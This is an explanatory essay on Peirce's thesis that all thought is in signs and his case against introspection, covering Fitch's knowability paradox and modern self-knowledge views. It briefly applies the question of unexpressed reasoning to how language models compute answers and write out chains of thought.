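# Whether all thought is in signs, and what that means for knowing unexpressed reasoning

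## What it means to say that all thought is in signs

The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) spent most of his life working on a general theory of signs. In *Questions Concerning Certain Faculties Claimed for Man* (1868), he argued that all thought is in signs. For Peirce, a sign is anything that stands for an object to something that interprets it, so signs include pictures, symptoms and thoughts as well as words. He reasoned that outward facts are the only evidence of thought, and that they are evidence only of thought in signs. His argument bears on how much anyone can know about reasoning that the reasoner never expressed. That question now also arises for language models, computer programs that produce text and often write out reasoning before they answer.

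Unexpressed reasoning is reasoning that contributed to a conclusion but that the reasoner did not put into words or other public signs. For example, a woman is asked which weekday ends a leap year that begins on a Monday. She correctly answers "Tuesday" and writes underneath that a leap year has 366 days, which is 52 weeks plus two days, and that the two extra days are a Monday and a Tuesday. Her explanation is correct, but she may have reached the answer another way. She may have remembered that 2024 began on a Monday and ended on a Tuesday, then done the division because one remembered year is a poor justification. She may have pictured a calendar, or she may have done the division first but left out steps too familiar to write down. Peirce similarly noticed that people recognise their friends' faces by certain appearances but cannot say what those appearances are.

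Now suppose a language model gets the same question and produces the same answer with the same two lines. We can again ask what else happened, but this time we are asking about a program's calculations rather than a person's thinking, and what is true of the woman may not be true of the program.

### Sign, object and interpretant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains Peirce's basic terms with a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign, and the mole is its object, the thing the sign stands for. The interpretant is the further thought, action or habit that the sign produces in whatever interprets it. In this example, it is the gardener's thought that there is a mole under the grass. All three have to be there. Peirce wrote in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, his second paper of 1868, that a thing nobody takes as a sign is a sign only in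 the sense in which an unseen flower is red.

The molehill is a sign of a mole because moles make mounds of this kind. The gardener can ignore most of its other features, such as its colour, which depends on the soil, and its size, which depends on the size of the mole. Peirce defined a sign as standing for its object in some particular respect. He called its other features its material qualities, and his examples were the three letters of the word "man" and the flatness of a picture.

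The gardener's thought is also about the mole, so it can serve as a sign of the mole to her next thought, perhaps that the animal will surface again by the fence. In 1868 Peirce held that every interpretant is itself a sign, which leads to endless chains of signs, but he later relaxed this requirement. Marty (1997), who collected Peirce's definitions of "sign" from 1865 to 1911, includes a 1904 letter in which Peirce allows interpretants that are not signs, and a 1907 manuscript in which he says a sign can mean a feeling or an existing thing or fact. If the gardener sees the mound and simply fetches a trap, her action is an interpretant.

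Peirce was less consistent about whether the interpreter has to be conscious. In a 1902 dictionary entry, he wrote that "intelligent consciousness must enter into the series" of interpretants. In a manuscript from about the same year, he doubted that understanding a sign requires consciousness. In a 1908 letter to Lady Welby, he defined a sign by its effect "upon a person", but said he had added those words only because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. His texts favour the broader conception but don't settle the question.

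Peirce also sorted signs by what connects them with their objects. The definitions that Peirce, in *What Is a Sign?*, gave in 1894 are the simplest:

- An icon stands for its object by resembling it, as a portrait does.
- An index stands for its object through a physical connection with it, as a weathercock does for the wind and a molehill for a mole.
- A symbol stands for its object through usage or habit, as the word "bird" does.

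One sign can belong to more than one of these classes. A map resembles the land, but nobody can use it to locate the land unless something on it connects with a place they already know. Peirce thought that reasoning always mixes the classes, and his example is an argument about the Bible. According to the Bible, Enoch and Elijah were caught up into heaven, so either the Bible is wrong or not all men are mortal. The reasoner needs indices to fix which book and which world of men the argument is about, an icon ("some sort of mental diagram") to see that the alternatives follow, and symbols for the rest. This view was a change from the 1860s, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce treated symbols as the proper subject of logic because he thought nobody could construct an argument from icons or indices alone.

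### Three claims that are easy to run together

The wide claim is that all thought is in signs of some kind, which need not be words. Peirce wrote that whenever people think, they have present to consciousness "some feeling, image, conception, or other representation" that serves as a sign. If the woman with the leap year pictured a calendar, the picture was as much a sign as the sentence she wrote. The claim has content despite the length of Peirce's list, because it excludes a thought that is complete in a single instant and that no later thought takes up.

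The language claim is that all thought is in the words of a natural language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) uses "natural language" to mean a language that people acquire by learning, such as English, Japanese or American Sign Language. If the language claim is true, the woman found her answer in words, even if her lips never moved. The idea of thinking as silent speech is much older than Peirce. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (189e–190a), Socrates describes thinking as the soul's conversation with itself, and an opinion as the statement it settles on and makes silently to itself.

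The evidence claim is that people can know thought, including their own, only by inference from outward facts. It leaves open what thought is made of. An onlooker has to infer how the woman got to "Tuesday" from her two lines, the speed of her answer, and perhaps her glance at the calendar on the wall. If the claim is true, she too knows how she got there only by inference from outward facts. Anyone who rejects the claim believes in introspection, which here means knowledge of one's own mind that is not inferred from outward facts.

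Peirce held the wide claim, that all thought is in signs, without holding that all thought is in words. *Mon cerveau est localisé dans mon encrier* (Meyer-Krahmer, 2013), a study of the drawings in his manuscripts, quotes a page he wrote in 1909: "I do not think I ever reflect in words: I employ visual diagrams". He added that this was his natural language for communing with himself. The philosopher Jerry Fodor separated the two claims differently. He proposed that we think in an innate mental language, often called Mentalese. If so, silent English can at most express a thought that has already occurred in Mentalese.

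One can also hold the language claim, and the wide claim with it, while rejecting the evidence claim. Someone may be convinced that she thinks in English and that she knows this directly, because she hears the words in her head. Many philosophers would agree that she knows it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inner speech as often available to introspection, so that each person has a way of knowing about her own that nobody else has.

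A person can also accept the evidence claim and reject the other two. A psychologist would do this if he believed that "Tuesday" came from a process with no signs in it, a bare readiness to give that answer, and that the woman could learn of this readiness only from how quickly and firmly she replied. Peirce thought this position untenable and tried to show why in his proof of the wide claim. Peter Carruthers, a living philosopher, holds a view that overlaps with the evidence claim. He argues that people first learn that they have a particular belief from its verbal expression, aloud or in inner speech, and that the belief is distinct from those words. He does not go as far as Peirce, who admitted only outward facts as evidence, because he also counts inner speech.

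The two claims are not fully independent. Words are signs, so the language claim implies the wide claim. The wide claim does not imply the language claim, so a person who reasons well without words would be a counterexample to the language claim but not to the wide claim.

### The papers of 1868

Peirce made the wide claim as part of an attack on René Descartes's philosophy. The attack ran through three papers in the *Journal of Speculative Philosophy*, two dated 1868 and the third 1869. Joseph Ransdell, in *Editorial Notes*, reports that scholars commonly rank them among Peirce's most important writings.

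Descartes had taught that philosophy must begin with universal doubt and that the final test of certainty lies in the individual consciousness. Peirce rejected both claims. He wrote that nobody can doubt everything at will; people begin with the prejudices they have and come to doubt one when they find a positive reason to. Against the second claim, he pointed out that metaphysicians all agree that their subject is far more certain than physics but agree on nothing else, whereas in the successful sciences a theory stays on probation until investigators agree about it. He also wanted philosophers to combine many arguments, like the slender fibres of a cable, instead of relying on a single chain of inference, which is only as strong as its weakest link.

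The first paper asks of several supposed powers of the mind whether there is any reason to believe in them. Its rule is that a special power needs evidence: if powers already known to exist can explain the facts, there is no ground for adding another. The second paper opens by collecting the results in four denials:

1. People have no power of introspection. All their knowledge of the inner world comes by hypothetical reasoning from their knowledge of external facts.
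2. People have no power of intuition. Previous cognitions determine every cognition.
3. People have no power of thinking without signs.
4. People have no conception of the absolutely incognizable, that is, of something that could not possibly be known.

Two of the terms have special senses. Peirce used "hypothetical reasoning" to mean inference to a supposition that would account for the facts, and he illustrated it with a coded text. The reader notices that one character makes up about 11 per cent of the text, tries "e" for it, makes similar guesses for other characters, and accepts the key if the result makes sense in English. According to the first denial, people know their own minds in roughly the way this reader knows the key. Peirce defined an intuition as a cognition that no previous cognition of the same object determines, something like a premise that is not itself a conclusion.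 He used touch as one case against intuition. People can tell one cloth from another by feel, but only by moving their fingers over it, which he took to show that they compare sensations from different moments.

The first denial is the evidence claim and the third is the wide claim. The language claim is not among the four. Peirce wrote that the four denials "cannot be regarded as certain" and proposed to test them further by tracing their consequences. His case for the third also draws on the first and on the idea behind the fourth.

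### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the question about the leap year, the program first turns each token into a list of numbers, which then pass through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of calculations whose settings were fixed during training. It updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before it, so the numbers for "year" can reflect that the previous word was "leap". After the last layer, the program scores every token in its vocabulary and selects one, usually one with a high score. This run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

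Activations, or hidden states, are the numbers that the layers compute during a forward pass. They change with the text, whereas the settings stay the same. They do not appear in the output, and a person who looked at them would see long lists of unlabeled numbers.

Many current models write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. They produce its tokens as they do any others, one forward pass at a time. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calls the trace a valuable tool for overseeing AI models, and considers the case in which one treats its tokens as interpretable and the hidden states as not. "Interpretable" there means roughly "understandable to people", which is narrower than anything Peirce meant by interpretation. The division matters to developers as well as to philosophers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of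 Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) want AI systems whose sophisticated reasoning humans can understand.

Written reasoning can contribute to an answer only if it comes before the answer. If the model writes "366 days is 52 weeks and two days" and then "Tuesday", the forward pass that produces "Tuesday" can use the division because it is in the input. If the model writes "Tuesday" first, the written division cannot have contributed, although the activations that produced "Tuesday" may have included a similar calculation. In either order, each token of the division came from its own forward pass, with activations that do not appear in the text.

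## Peirce's argument that thought without signs does not exist

Peirce argued for the wide claim in one short paragraph of his first 1868 paper, under the question "Whether we can think without signs". The argument has five steps:

1. People can know thought only from outward facts.
2. Outward facts can show only thought in signs.
3. So people can know only thought in signs.
4. Thought that nobody can know does not exist.
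5. So all thought is in signs.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1, 2 and 4 has to accept the conclusion. By step 4, somebody could know of any given thought. By step 1, that person would have to know of it from outward facts, and by step 2, outward facts could not show it unless it was in signs. The word "can" in step 2 is essential. Peirce first observed that people who look to outward facts find only thought in signs, then added that "plainly" such facts could not be evidence of any other thought. The observation alone would prove only that all the thought anyone has found so far is in signs.

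Step 1 is the evidence claim, which Peirce had argued for under the previous question. Even if that claim is true, steps 2 and 4 have problems.

### What outward facts can show

Peirce gave no reason for step 2 beyond the word "plainly". Someone who looks for thought in outward facts will probably look first at speech, writing, drawings and gestures, which are all signs. But other outward facts can also be evidence of thought. Suppose an experimenter gives the woman from the leap-year example seven keys, one for each weekday. She presses "Tuesday" after six seconds, although she needs less than one second for a weekday she remembers. The delay is evidence that she worked something out. A blush can be evidence that a man has just remembered an embarrassing remark, and a brain recording might be evidence that someone is doing sums.

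In Peirce's wide sense, the delay, the blush and the recording are all signs, because each has a physical connection with the thought it reveals. Step 2 then holds, because any evidence of a thought is a sign of it. But evidence of anything is a sign of it in this sense. A molehill is a sign of a mole, but that doesn't show that the mole is made of signs. Likewise, the delay is a sign that the woman calculated, whether or not she calculated in signs. "Thought in signs" now means only "thought that some outward sign reveals", so the argument no longer shows that the thought itself was in signs.

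If the delay does not count as a sign, perhaps because "signs" means the words, pictures and diagrams that people think with, then step 2 is false. The woman said and drew nothing, but the delay gives the experimenter evidence that she was thinking. It would be equally good evidence of a process that used no words or pictures.

A defender of Peirce might reply that a delay before answering shows only that a person was thinking, not what she thought. Better experiments would weaken this reply. If she takes longer the further the answer lies from Monday, she is probably counting through the days. The experimenter would then know something about her method, but not whether she counted in words, in images or in neither.

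Peirce gave another reply in *Questions on Reality*, three drafts from the winter and spring of 1868. He called thought "something supposed from some manifestation of mind" and inferred that it exists only so far as it is manifested. He concluded that whether people must think in signs is "no matter of fact but only of meaning". This makes step 2 true by definition. But if the process behind the woman's six seconds had no expression, Peirce could refuse to call it thought, and it would still have produced her answer. Anyone who wants to know how she got to "Tuesday" wants to know about that process.

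A better repair starts from the fact that a thought can show up in outward facts only if it has effects. When the woman presses "Tuesday" because of a thought about the leap year, her action responds to what the thought was about, and Peirce later allowed actions to be interpretants. Her thought then stands for an object to something that interprets it, so it is a sign. This repair does not obviously cover a thought whose only effect is a blush or a change in blood flow, since these need not interpret anything. It also relies on the idea that thoughts get interpreted, so it supports the wide claim by a different argument from the one about outward evidence.

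### Whether anything real could be unknowable

One could accept steps 1 to 3 and conclude only that thought without signs, if there is any, will stay hidden. Step 4 is meant to rule out such hidden thought. Peirce defended this step under the paper's next question, whether a sign can mean something "absolutely incognizable", or impossible for anyone to know.

Peirce argued that people get all their conceptions by abstracting from experience and combining the results. Nothing absolutely incognizable occurs in experience, so nobody has a conception of the absolutely incognizable. The meaning of a term is the conception it conveys, so no term can mean such a thing. He concluded that "cognizable" and "being" are synonymous.

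Peirce denied that people can form a concept of the incognizable by putting "not" together with "cognizable". He argued that "not" expresses no concept of its own and works only in combination with other words. He added that the cognizable is the highest concept anyone can reach, so "not cognizable", if it were a concept, would have the form "A, not-A" and contradict itself.

This reply assumes the point in dispute, because the cognizable is the highest concept only if nobody can conceive of anything beyond it. People also understand negative descriptions of things they could never observe as described. For instance, nobody can see a flower while it is unseen, but people understand the phrase "unseen flower", an example Peirce himself used. He could answer that somebody might still see that flower, but the phrase would have a meaning even if nobody could.

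The second paper of 1868 raises a further difficulty, because in it Peirce called "the absolutely incognizable" a meaningless word. If it is meaningless, so is step 4, which uses the same idea to say what does not exist. He needs to say instead that the idea contradicts itself. Step 4 would then be true in the way that "no triangle has four sides" is true, but the claim that the idea contradicts itself depends on the reply about "not".

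In one of the drafts, Peirce gave a different argument that thought can be known. He reasoned that since thought is in signs, and people can always infer a thought from a sign, there must be grounds for inferring any thought that exists. This argument can't support step 4, because it assumes the conclusion in step 5.

Peirce set a low standard for knowing. His example was the sentence "all ruminants are cloven-hoofed", which covers a possibly infinite number of animals. Nobody could examine them all, but he said people can still know it with probability, by induction. By that standard, a thought is cognizable if someone could have good evidence of it, even without certainty.

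Peirce also distinguished what nobody knows from what nobody could know. The woman may picture a calendar, forget it within a minute and never be asked about it. Step 4 does not imply that she pictured nothing, because someone could have found out before she forgot. Peirce wrote that over against any cognition there is "an unknown but knowable reality". In the third draft of the paper, he offered readers who would not accept the full principle a weaker one, that a cognition does not exist if it "never can be known and never can have been known". The weaker principle allows for a thought whose traces have all disappeared, provided that someone could once have detected it.

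Peirce did not always keep to the distinction. He wrote under the seventh question of the published paper that a cognition "only exists so far as it is known", which would make the forgotten calendar impossible. A few years later, he held the opposite. He argued in drafts from 1872 and 1873, collected as *Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873"*, that an emotion exists in the mind whether or not the person is distinctly conscious of it. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he wrote that a dream is real if somebody really dreamt it, and that its content does not depend on what anybody thinks the person dreamt.

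His understanding of "could" changed too. According to *Peirce's Modal Shift* (2007), a study of his views on possibility, he long defined "possible" and "necessary" in terms of states of information. He criticised that account in 1896 and in 1905 described the change as a return to the doctrine of "real possibility". On the later view, it can be a fact about the world that the woman's thought was discoverable, whatever information anyone had.

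### From "knowable" to "known"

The difference between knowable and known is harder to maintain than Peirce realised. In an anonymous referee report of 1945, the logician Alonzo Church suggested an argument against the thesis that every truth is knowable, and Frederic Fitch published it in 1963 (Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri 2024, *Unknowable Truths*). According to the argument, if every truth can be known, then every truth is known by someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) lists Peirce's theory of truth among the argument's possible targets.

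Kq means "someone, at some time, knows that q". The derivation uses four rules: anyone who knows two things together knows each of them; anything someone knows is true; anything provable without assumptions is necessarily true; and anything necessarily false is impossible.

1. Assume that for every truth p, it is possible that Kp.
2. Assume that q is a truth nobody ever knows: q and not-Kq.
3. Line 2 is itself a truth, so by line 1 it is possible that K(q and not-Kq).
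4. Suppose, to test this, that K(q and not-Kq).
5. Then Kq and K(not-Kq), because whoever knows two things together knows each of them.
6. Then Kq and not-Kq, because whatever someone knows is true.
7. Line 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false: not-K(q and not-Kq).
8. The reasoning from line 4 to line 7 used neither assumption, so line 7 is necessarily true.
9. It is therefore impossible that K(q and not-Kq), which contradicts line 3.
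10. So if line 1 is true, there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
11. So for every truth p, Kp.

Suppose the woman pictured a calendar before she answered, and nobody, herself included, ever knows that she did. Nobody could know that both of these things are true, because anyone who learned about the calendar would make the second one false. So if every truth is knowable, there can be no truth of this kind, and somebody at some time must know of every thought that anyone has ever had.

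Peirce rejected this consequence of his principle that being and cognizability are the same. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, he wrote that no number could express how far the unknown exceeds the known.

### Narrower principles

Philosophers disagree about whether the derivation goes wrong, and if so where. Timothy Williamson suggested in 1982 that those who believe every truth is knowable should adopt intuitionistic logic, which does not allow the step from "it is not the case that not-p" to "p". The derivation then reaches line 10 but not line 11. Peirce might have had some sympathy with this. *Of Hopes and Hinges*, Klemick's study of Peirce's theory of truth, reports that Peirce regarded the general law of excluded middle (for any p, either p or not-p is true) as an unjustified leap. But even in intuitionistic logic, the assumption in line 1 implies that if nobody ever knows p, then not-p.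 So if nobody ever learned that the woman pictured a calendar, it would follow that she did not picture one.

Other philosophers keep ordinary logic and narrow the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes:

- Dorothy Edgington applies it to actual truths. If p is true in the actual situation, then in some possible situation someone knows that p is true in the actual one.
- Neil Tennant applies it only to statements that someone could know without contradiction.
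- Michael Dummett applies it only to basic statements and defines the truth of compound statements in terms of their parts.

Edgington's principle implies that there is a possible situation in which a friend asked the woman in time and knows that, in our situation, she pictured a calendar and nobody found out. Williamson objected that the friend has no way to think about our situation in particular, because nothing that happens here affects the friend, and the friend's word "actual" would refer to the friend's own situation. Edgington answered that the friend can think about our situation if the two situations share the relevant causal history.

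Tennant excludes "she pictured a calendar and nobody ever knows it" because knowing it would involve a contradiction, while Dummett excludes it because it is compound. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig complained that Tennant had no reason for his restriction except to avoid the paradox, and in *Restriction strategies for knowability* Kvanvig called this whole approach a non-starter. Tennant replied that his principle still captures the two sides' disagreement over whether some truths are unknowable for reasons other than logic.

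Williamson also constructed a pair of statements that seem to pass Tennant's test but together lead to a contradiction. Suppose that a fragment of Roman pottery lies at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it, and let n be the number of books actually on Williamson's desk. The first statement is "There is a fragment at that spot, and if anyone ever knows that there is, n is even". It is true because the fragment is there and nobody ever knows it. Anyone who knew the statement would know about the fragment, so n would be even in any possible case where someone knew it. A given number is even in every possible case or in none, so n is even. The second statement replaces "even" with "odd", and the same reasoning proves that n is odd. Tennant answered that one of the two statements depends on an arithmetical falsehood, such as that 13 is even, so nobody could consistently know it and it fails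 his test.

Peirce's argument can avoid much of this dispute because step 4 needs only the principle that if someone has a thought, somebody could know that she has it. It does not require every truth about thoughts to be knowable. The derivation reaches line 3 by applying knowability to "she pictured a calendar and nobody ever knows it". The narrower principle does not apply to that sentence, because it reports a thought and adds that nobody ever knows of it. The principle does not apply to Williamson's sentence about the pottery either. The restriction is not arbitrary here, since Peirce's conclusion concerns only thoughts.

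One danger remains, a derivation by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno that does not use the troublesome conjunction as an instance of the principle. It can be adapted to Peirce by assuming that a thought exists if and only if someone could know of it, and that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. Suppose again that nobody ever knows about the calendar. Somebody could know about it, and that person would also know that she knew, so somebody could know of this knowledge. Since knowing something is itself a cognition, the first assumption implies that this knowledge exists. Somebody therefore does know about the calendar, which contradicts the supposition.

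Peirce can reject both assumptions. Step 4 requires only that whatever exists can be known, so he can drop the claim that "existing" and "knowable" are synonymous. He also had no reason to think that people always know what they know. In his drafts of the early 1870s, he imagined a mind that reasons without ever knowing that it reasons.

The narrower principle still needs its own support, since Peirce's defence of step 4 was about being in general. Support might come from his second paper of 1868, where he argued that seeing does not involve a fully detailed inner picture. He wrote that it makes no sense to suppose something in the mind that "never has the least effect on what we are conscious of knowing". This is a good reason to leave such things out of an explanation, but it doesn't prove that they don't exist. A process could also affect what a person does without affecting what she is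 conscious of knowing.

### Facts that leave no trace

Some thoughts leave no trace, such as what a sailor was thinking one night two thousand years ago. In 1872 and 1873, Peirce compared reality with hardness and weight. An inkstand is heavy because it would fall if someone took away its support, even if nobody ever does. A person can likewise have mental faculties they never have occasion to use. A thought could be knowable in the same way, because someone would have discovered it under the right circumstances. The sailor's case is harder, since no inquiry starting today seems able to discover what he thought.

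Peirce raised the problem himself in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, where he asked about forgotten facts of history and the lost books of the ancients. He replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that investigation, carried far enough, would fail to answer any given question with a clear meaning. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have said that people could ever learn what the stars are made of.

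Klemick thinks this reply is weak, and gives the example of how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. Peirce needs a reason to believe that inquiry would recover every lost fact, and the success with the stars does not provide one, though it may be rash to say that a particular fact will never be discovered.

In later statements collected by Klemick, Peirce continued to deny that there are unknowable realities, but he stopped claiming to know which questions have answers. In 1885 he called the idea of an unknowable reality nonsense, and in 1905 he wrote that if opinion would never settle on an answer to a question, the question has no true answer. In 1893, however, he wrote that inquirers are entitled only to hope that the community will reach a conclusion on the questions they are working on. In 1901 he compared them to a whist player who assumes that the cards lie in the one way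 that would let him win, and wrote that logic allows the player "a hope, and not a belief". He added that needing an assumption does not make it true, just as needing 500 dollars in the bank to cover his cheques had never increased his balance.

A hope like this is enough to start an inquiry, but it cannot serve as a premise in a proof that something does not exist. Peirce's 1905 view would go further and imply that if no inquiry would ever settle what the sailor was thinking, there is no truth about it. That is hard to accept, and it fits badly with what Peirce had said about dreams. His weaker principle of 1868 avoids the problem because it requires only that someone could have known of the thought at some time, and a companion might have learned of it by asking the sailor that night.

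### The repaired argument

With these changes, the argument reads:

1. People can know thought only from outward facts.
2. Outward facts can show a thought only by being signs of it.
3. If a thought occurs, somebody could have known of it at some time.
4. So for every thought, there could have been an outward sign of it.

This conclusion is weaker than the wide claim, because a thought can have an outward sign without being in signs itself. To reach the wide claim, Peirce needs to add that every thought is a sign to whatever follows it, whether that is another thought, an action or a habit. The argument then supports the wide claim, but mostly because of this added premise. It doesn't support the language claim, since the signs need not be words. It doesn't support the evidence claim either, because it assumes that claim as its first premise.

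In the woman's case, the repaired argument implies that some outward fact could have revealed how she reached "Tuesday", but not that anyone recorded that fact or that the two lines she wrote are a sign of it.

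## Whether a thought can be known except through its outward signs

The evidence claim implies that people know their own thoughts only by inference from outward facts, which few people believe. If the woman with the leap year pictured a calendar, she seems to know that she did without checking anything she said or did. Peirce argued that this appearance is misleading under Question 4 of his first 1868 paper, where he asked whether people have any power of introspection.

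### Peirce's case against introspection

Peirce defined introspection as any knowledge of the internal world that does not come from external observation, whether perceived directly or inferred. His denial that we can introspect is therefore very broad. Suppose the woman notices a feeling of effort and infers that she must have been calculating. Her inference starts from an inner fact, so it would count as introspection by Peirce's definition, and he has to deny that she is capable of it.

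Peirce needed only the ordinary division between facts people regard as external, such as the colour of a brick, and facts they regard as internal, such as a mood. He did not assume that the external world is real. How red looks depends partly on the human mind, so a person can learn something about minds from seeing a red brick, but Peirce held that she would infer this from the brick's redness.

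Emotions are a harder case, because they seem to belong to the mind alone. Peirce's example was anger. Suppose a man finds that his neighbour has cut down his hedge. According to Peirce, the man's anger consists in his saying to himself that "this thing is vile, abominable, etc.", and by the time he says "I am angry" he is already becoming reasonable again. On this view, anger is a judgement about its object. Unlike the judgement that the hedge was two metres tall, it depends on the man's circumstances and disposition at the time. Peirce treated the sense of beauty and the moral sense the same way.

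Under Question 2, Peirce had proposed an account of how anyone learns that such judgements are partly about himself. A child who wants to move a table thinks of the table as fit to be moved, and does not think of himself as wanting anything. Other people contradict many of these judgements, and he notices that they too make judgements that everyone else denies. He concludes that some appearances are valid for only one person. Peirce compared the child with an adult who denies that he is angry when he is. Bystanders do often notice a person's anger before he does, which is some evidence for Peirce, though it could also mean that introspection exists and sometimes fails.

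Peirce discussed the will only briefly. He distinguished willing from desiring and said that willing is only the power to concentrate attention, which he equated with abstracting. He thought people infer that they have this power from the abstract objects they think about, just as they infer that they can see from the coloured objects around them. This is the weakest part of his case, because someone who decides to stand up in a minute's time seems to know of the decision before anything outward has happened, and an account of attention does not obviously explain how.

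In each case Peirce applied his rule that a special power needs evidence. One could object that introspection needs no such evidence because people feel that they know their own minds directly. Peirce answered that this feeling is evidence only if people can feel the difference between what they know directly and what they have inferred. He thought they could not, and gave the example of a conjuror named McAlister performing the Chinese rings trick. McAlister took two solid rings that were joined from the start, talked about them as though they were separate, and pretended to put them together. A spectator sitting close would have sworn that he saw the rings go together, when he had only inferred it.

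### What would defeat the argument

Peirce's argument is an inference to the simplest sufficient explanation, so it can show that nobody has a reason to believe in introspection, but not that introspection is impossible. In his second paper, Peirce wrote that investigators who accept this conclusion can admit a statement about what passes within a person only as a hypothesis needed to explain what happens in the external world.

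This rule does allow investigators to suppose that unexpressed reasoning occurs. Peirce asked whether the mind really goes through syllogisms. He doubted that a conclusion suddenly displaces two premises as one image might displace another. But a man who believes the premises, in the sense that he will act on them, is usually ready to act on the conclusion too. From this, Peirce inferred that something takes place in the organism that is "equivalent to the syllogistic process". An investigator who reasons this way learns what the hidden process achieves, but much less about how it works.

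A single fact that the known powers could not explain would defeat the argument, and the calendar example is a good candidate. Suppose the woman sits still with her eyes shut, pictures the last row of a December page, and afterwards says so. She was not watching herself, and an observer could not have told whether she was picturing a calendar or a list of seven names. Peirce could reply that she knows she was imagining from what she imagined. He had argued under Question 3 that imagined things differ so much from seen things that people can tell imagination from sight by the objects alone.

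But the calendar in her imagination is not an outward fact. If Peirce counts it as one, "outward" covers anything that anyone can picture, and the evidence claim excludes very little. If he doesn't, she knows something about her own mind that she did not infer from outward facts. His account of belief has the same problem. He wrote that people can discover what they believe partly by inference from the sensation of conviction that usually comes with believing, which does not look like an outward fact either. He could treat this sensation as he treated anger, as a judgement that some statement is certain, but that judgement would still be the person's own and unspoken.

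### Knowing a state by having it

Peirce was attacking a view held by René Descartes. In the usual reading of Descartes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) sets out, a person who attends carefully to her own thoughts can be certain that she is thinking, even if an evil genius deceives her about everything else. This suggests an argument against the evidence claim. If she can be more certain of her thoughts than of any outward fact, it seems she cannot have inferred them from such facts.

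Peirce answered a version of this argument that concerned a person's certainty of his own existence. He pointed out that a conclusion can be more certain than any one fact that supports it. When a dozen witnesses describe the same event, a listener may be surer of the event than of any single witness's honesty. This answer works less well against Descartes's own case, in which all outward facts are doubtful at once, and Peirce had to rely there on his view that nobody can sincerely doubt them all.

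Present-day defenders of direct knowledge usually claim less than Descartes did. Brie Gertler, in *Renewed Acquaintance*, asks readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to the feeling. She argues that some knowledge of such feelings is knowledge by acquaintance, a term she takes from Bertrand Russell, who used it for direct awareness without inference. In her version, it consists of judgements that meet three conditions:

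1. The judgement has a direct connection with the state that makes it true, and the connection is not merely causal.
2. Its justification depends only on the person's conscious states at that time.
3. It has a stronger justification than any empirical judgement that fails either of the other conditions.

She explains the direct connection by comparing attending to a pinch with pointing at a man at a party and saying "that man drinking a martini". The man and his glass cause things to look a certain way to the speaker, who may be wrong, since the glass could contain water. When a person attends to a pinch and thinks "I am feeling this", the feeling is the way things seem, rather than merely its cause, and it supplies part of the judgement's content.

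Eric Schwitzgebel objects that "seem" can refer either to how an experience feels or to what the person is inclined to believe about it. Gertler accepts the distinction and gives an example from Sydney Shoemaker in which the two differ. Members of a fraternity blindfold a new recruit, tell him they are going to cut his throat with a razor, and hold an icicle against his neck. He cries out, apparently believing that he is in pain. To avoid such errors, Gertler recommends withholding every belief about an experience that depends on background expectations. For example, a person looking at a hen with 48 speckles should not judge that her experience is of exactly 48 speckles. When Gertler applies this advice to a pinch, she finds it nearly impossible to doubt that her experience has the quality it seems to have.

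Peirce would not have accepted this as proof, since the spectator of the rings had no doubts either. But his argument about the rings shows only that people cannot always tell direct knowledge from inference. He distinguished having an intuition from knowing that one has it, so a person might know a feeling directly without being able to prove that she does. Gertler claims only that some judgements meet her conditions, so errors about other experiences do not refute her claim.

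William James raised a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that knowing a mental state requires classifying it, for instance as pain or as cold, and that mere contact with the state does not classify it. Gertler and others reply that a person can pick out a quality by attending to it, much as she can pick out a desk by pointing. This reply seems adequate for "I am feeling this", but less clearly so for "I am picturing a calendar", because the person must also know what makes her picture a picture of a calendar.

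Even where acquaintance works, it gives a person little knowledge of her reasoning. The judgements that Gertler defends concern only the experience a person has at the moment of judging, not its causes. The woman could know by acquaintance what her experience was like while it lasted, but not that the picture led her to "Tuesday".

### Finding out about oneself

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that people have any special way of finding out about themselves. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he held that people can find out the same sorts of things about themselves as about others, by much the same methods. His argument resembles Peirce's. Each person is always present to observe her own behaviour, so ordinary observation would explain why she usually knows more about herself than her friends do. Encyclopedia.com's article *Self-Knowledge* adds that other people sometimes read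 our emotions better than we do and can tell us when we are making up an explanation, although it concludes that each of us knows some things in a way that others cannot.

Ryle described much of this self-observation as eavesdropping on what we say, both aloud and silently to ourselves. He acknowledged that nobody else can overhear the silent part. This is a large concession on Peirce's question, because if the woman learns how she reached "Tuesday" by overhearing the silent words "two days left over", her evidence was not an outward fact.

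Ryle's view also faces a regress, described in MIT's *Self-Knowledge Seminar* (2015): if people know their own minds from evidence, how do they know what their evidence is? The seminar notes give the partial answer that lasting attitudes such as beliefs create no regress if the evidence for them is something other than such attitudes. A person might infer her beliefs from her silent speech and feelings, but she must then know of the speech and feelings in some other way.

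Peter Carruthers accepts this consequence. He proposes that people have a single faculty for detecting mental states, which evolved for understanding others and was only later used for self-knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the faculty takes in sensory data, combines them with background information, and produces beliefs about what someone thinks or wants. When people apply it to themselves, the data include inner speech, visual images and feelings. The woman might hear "two days left over" in her head, see part of a calendar and feel confident, and her mind would interpret these as evidence that she had judged that the year ends on a Tuesday.

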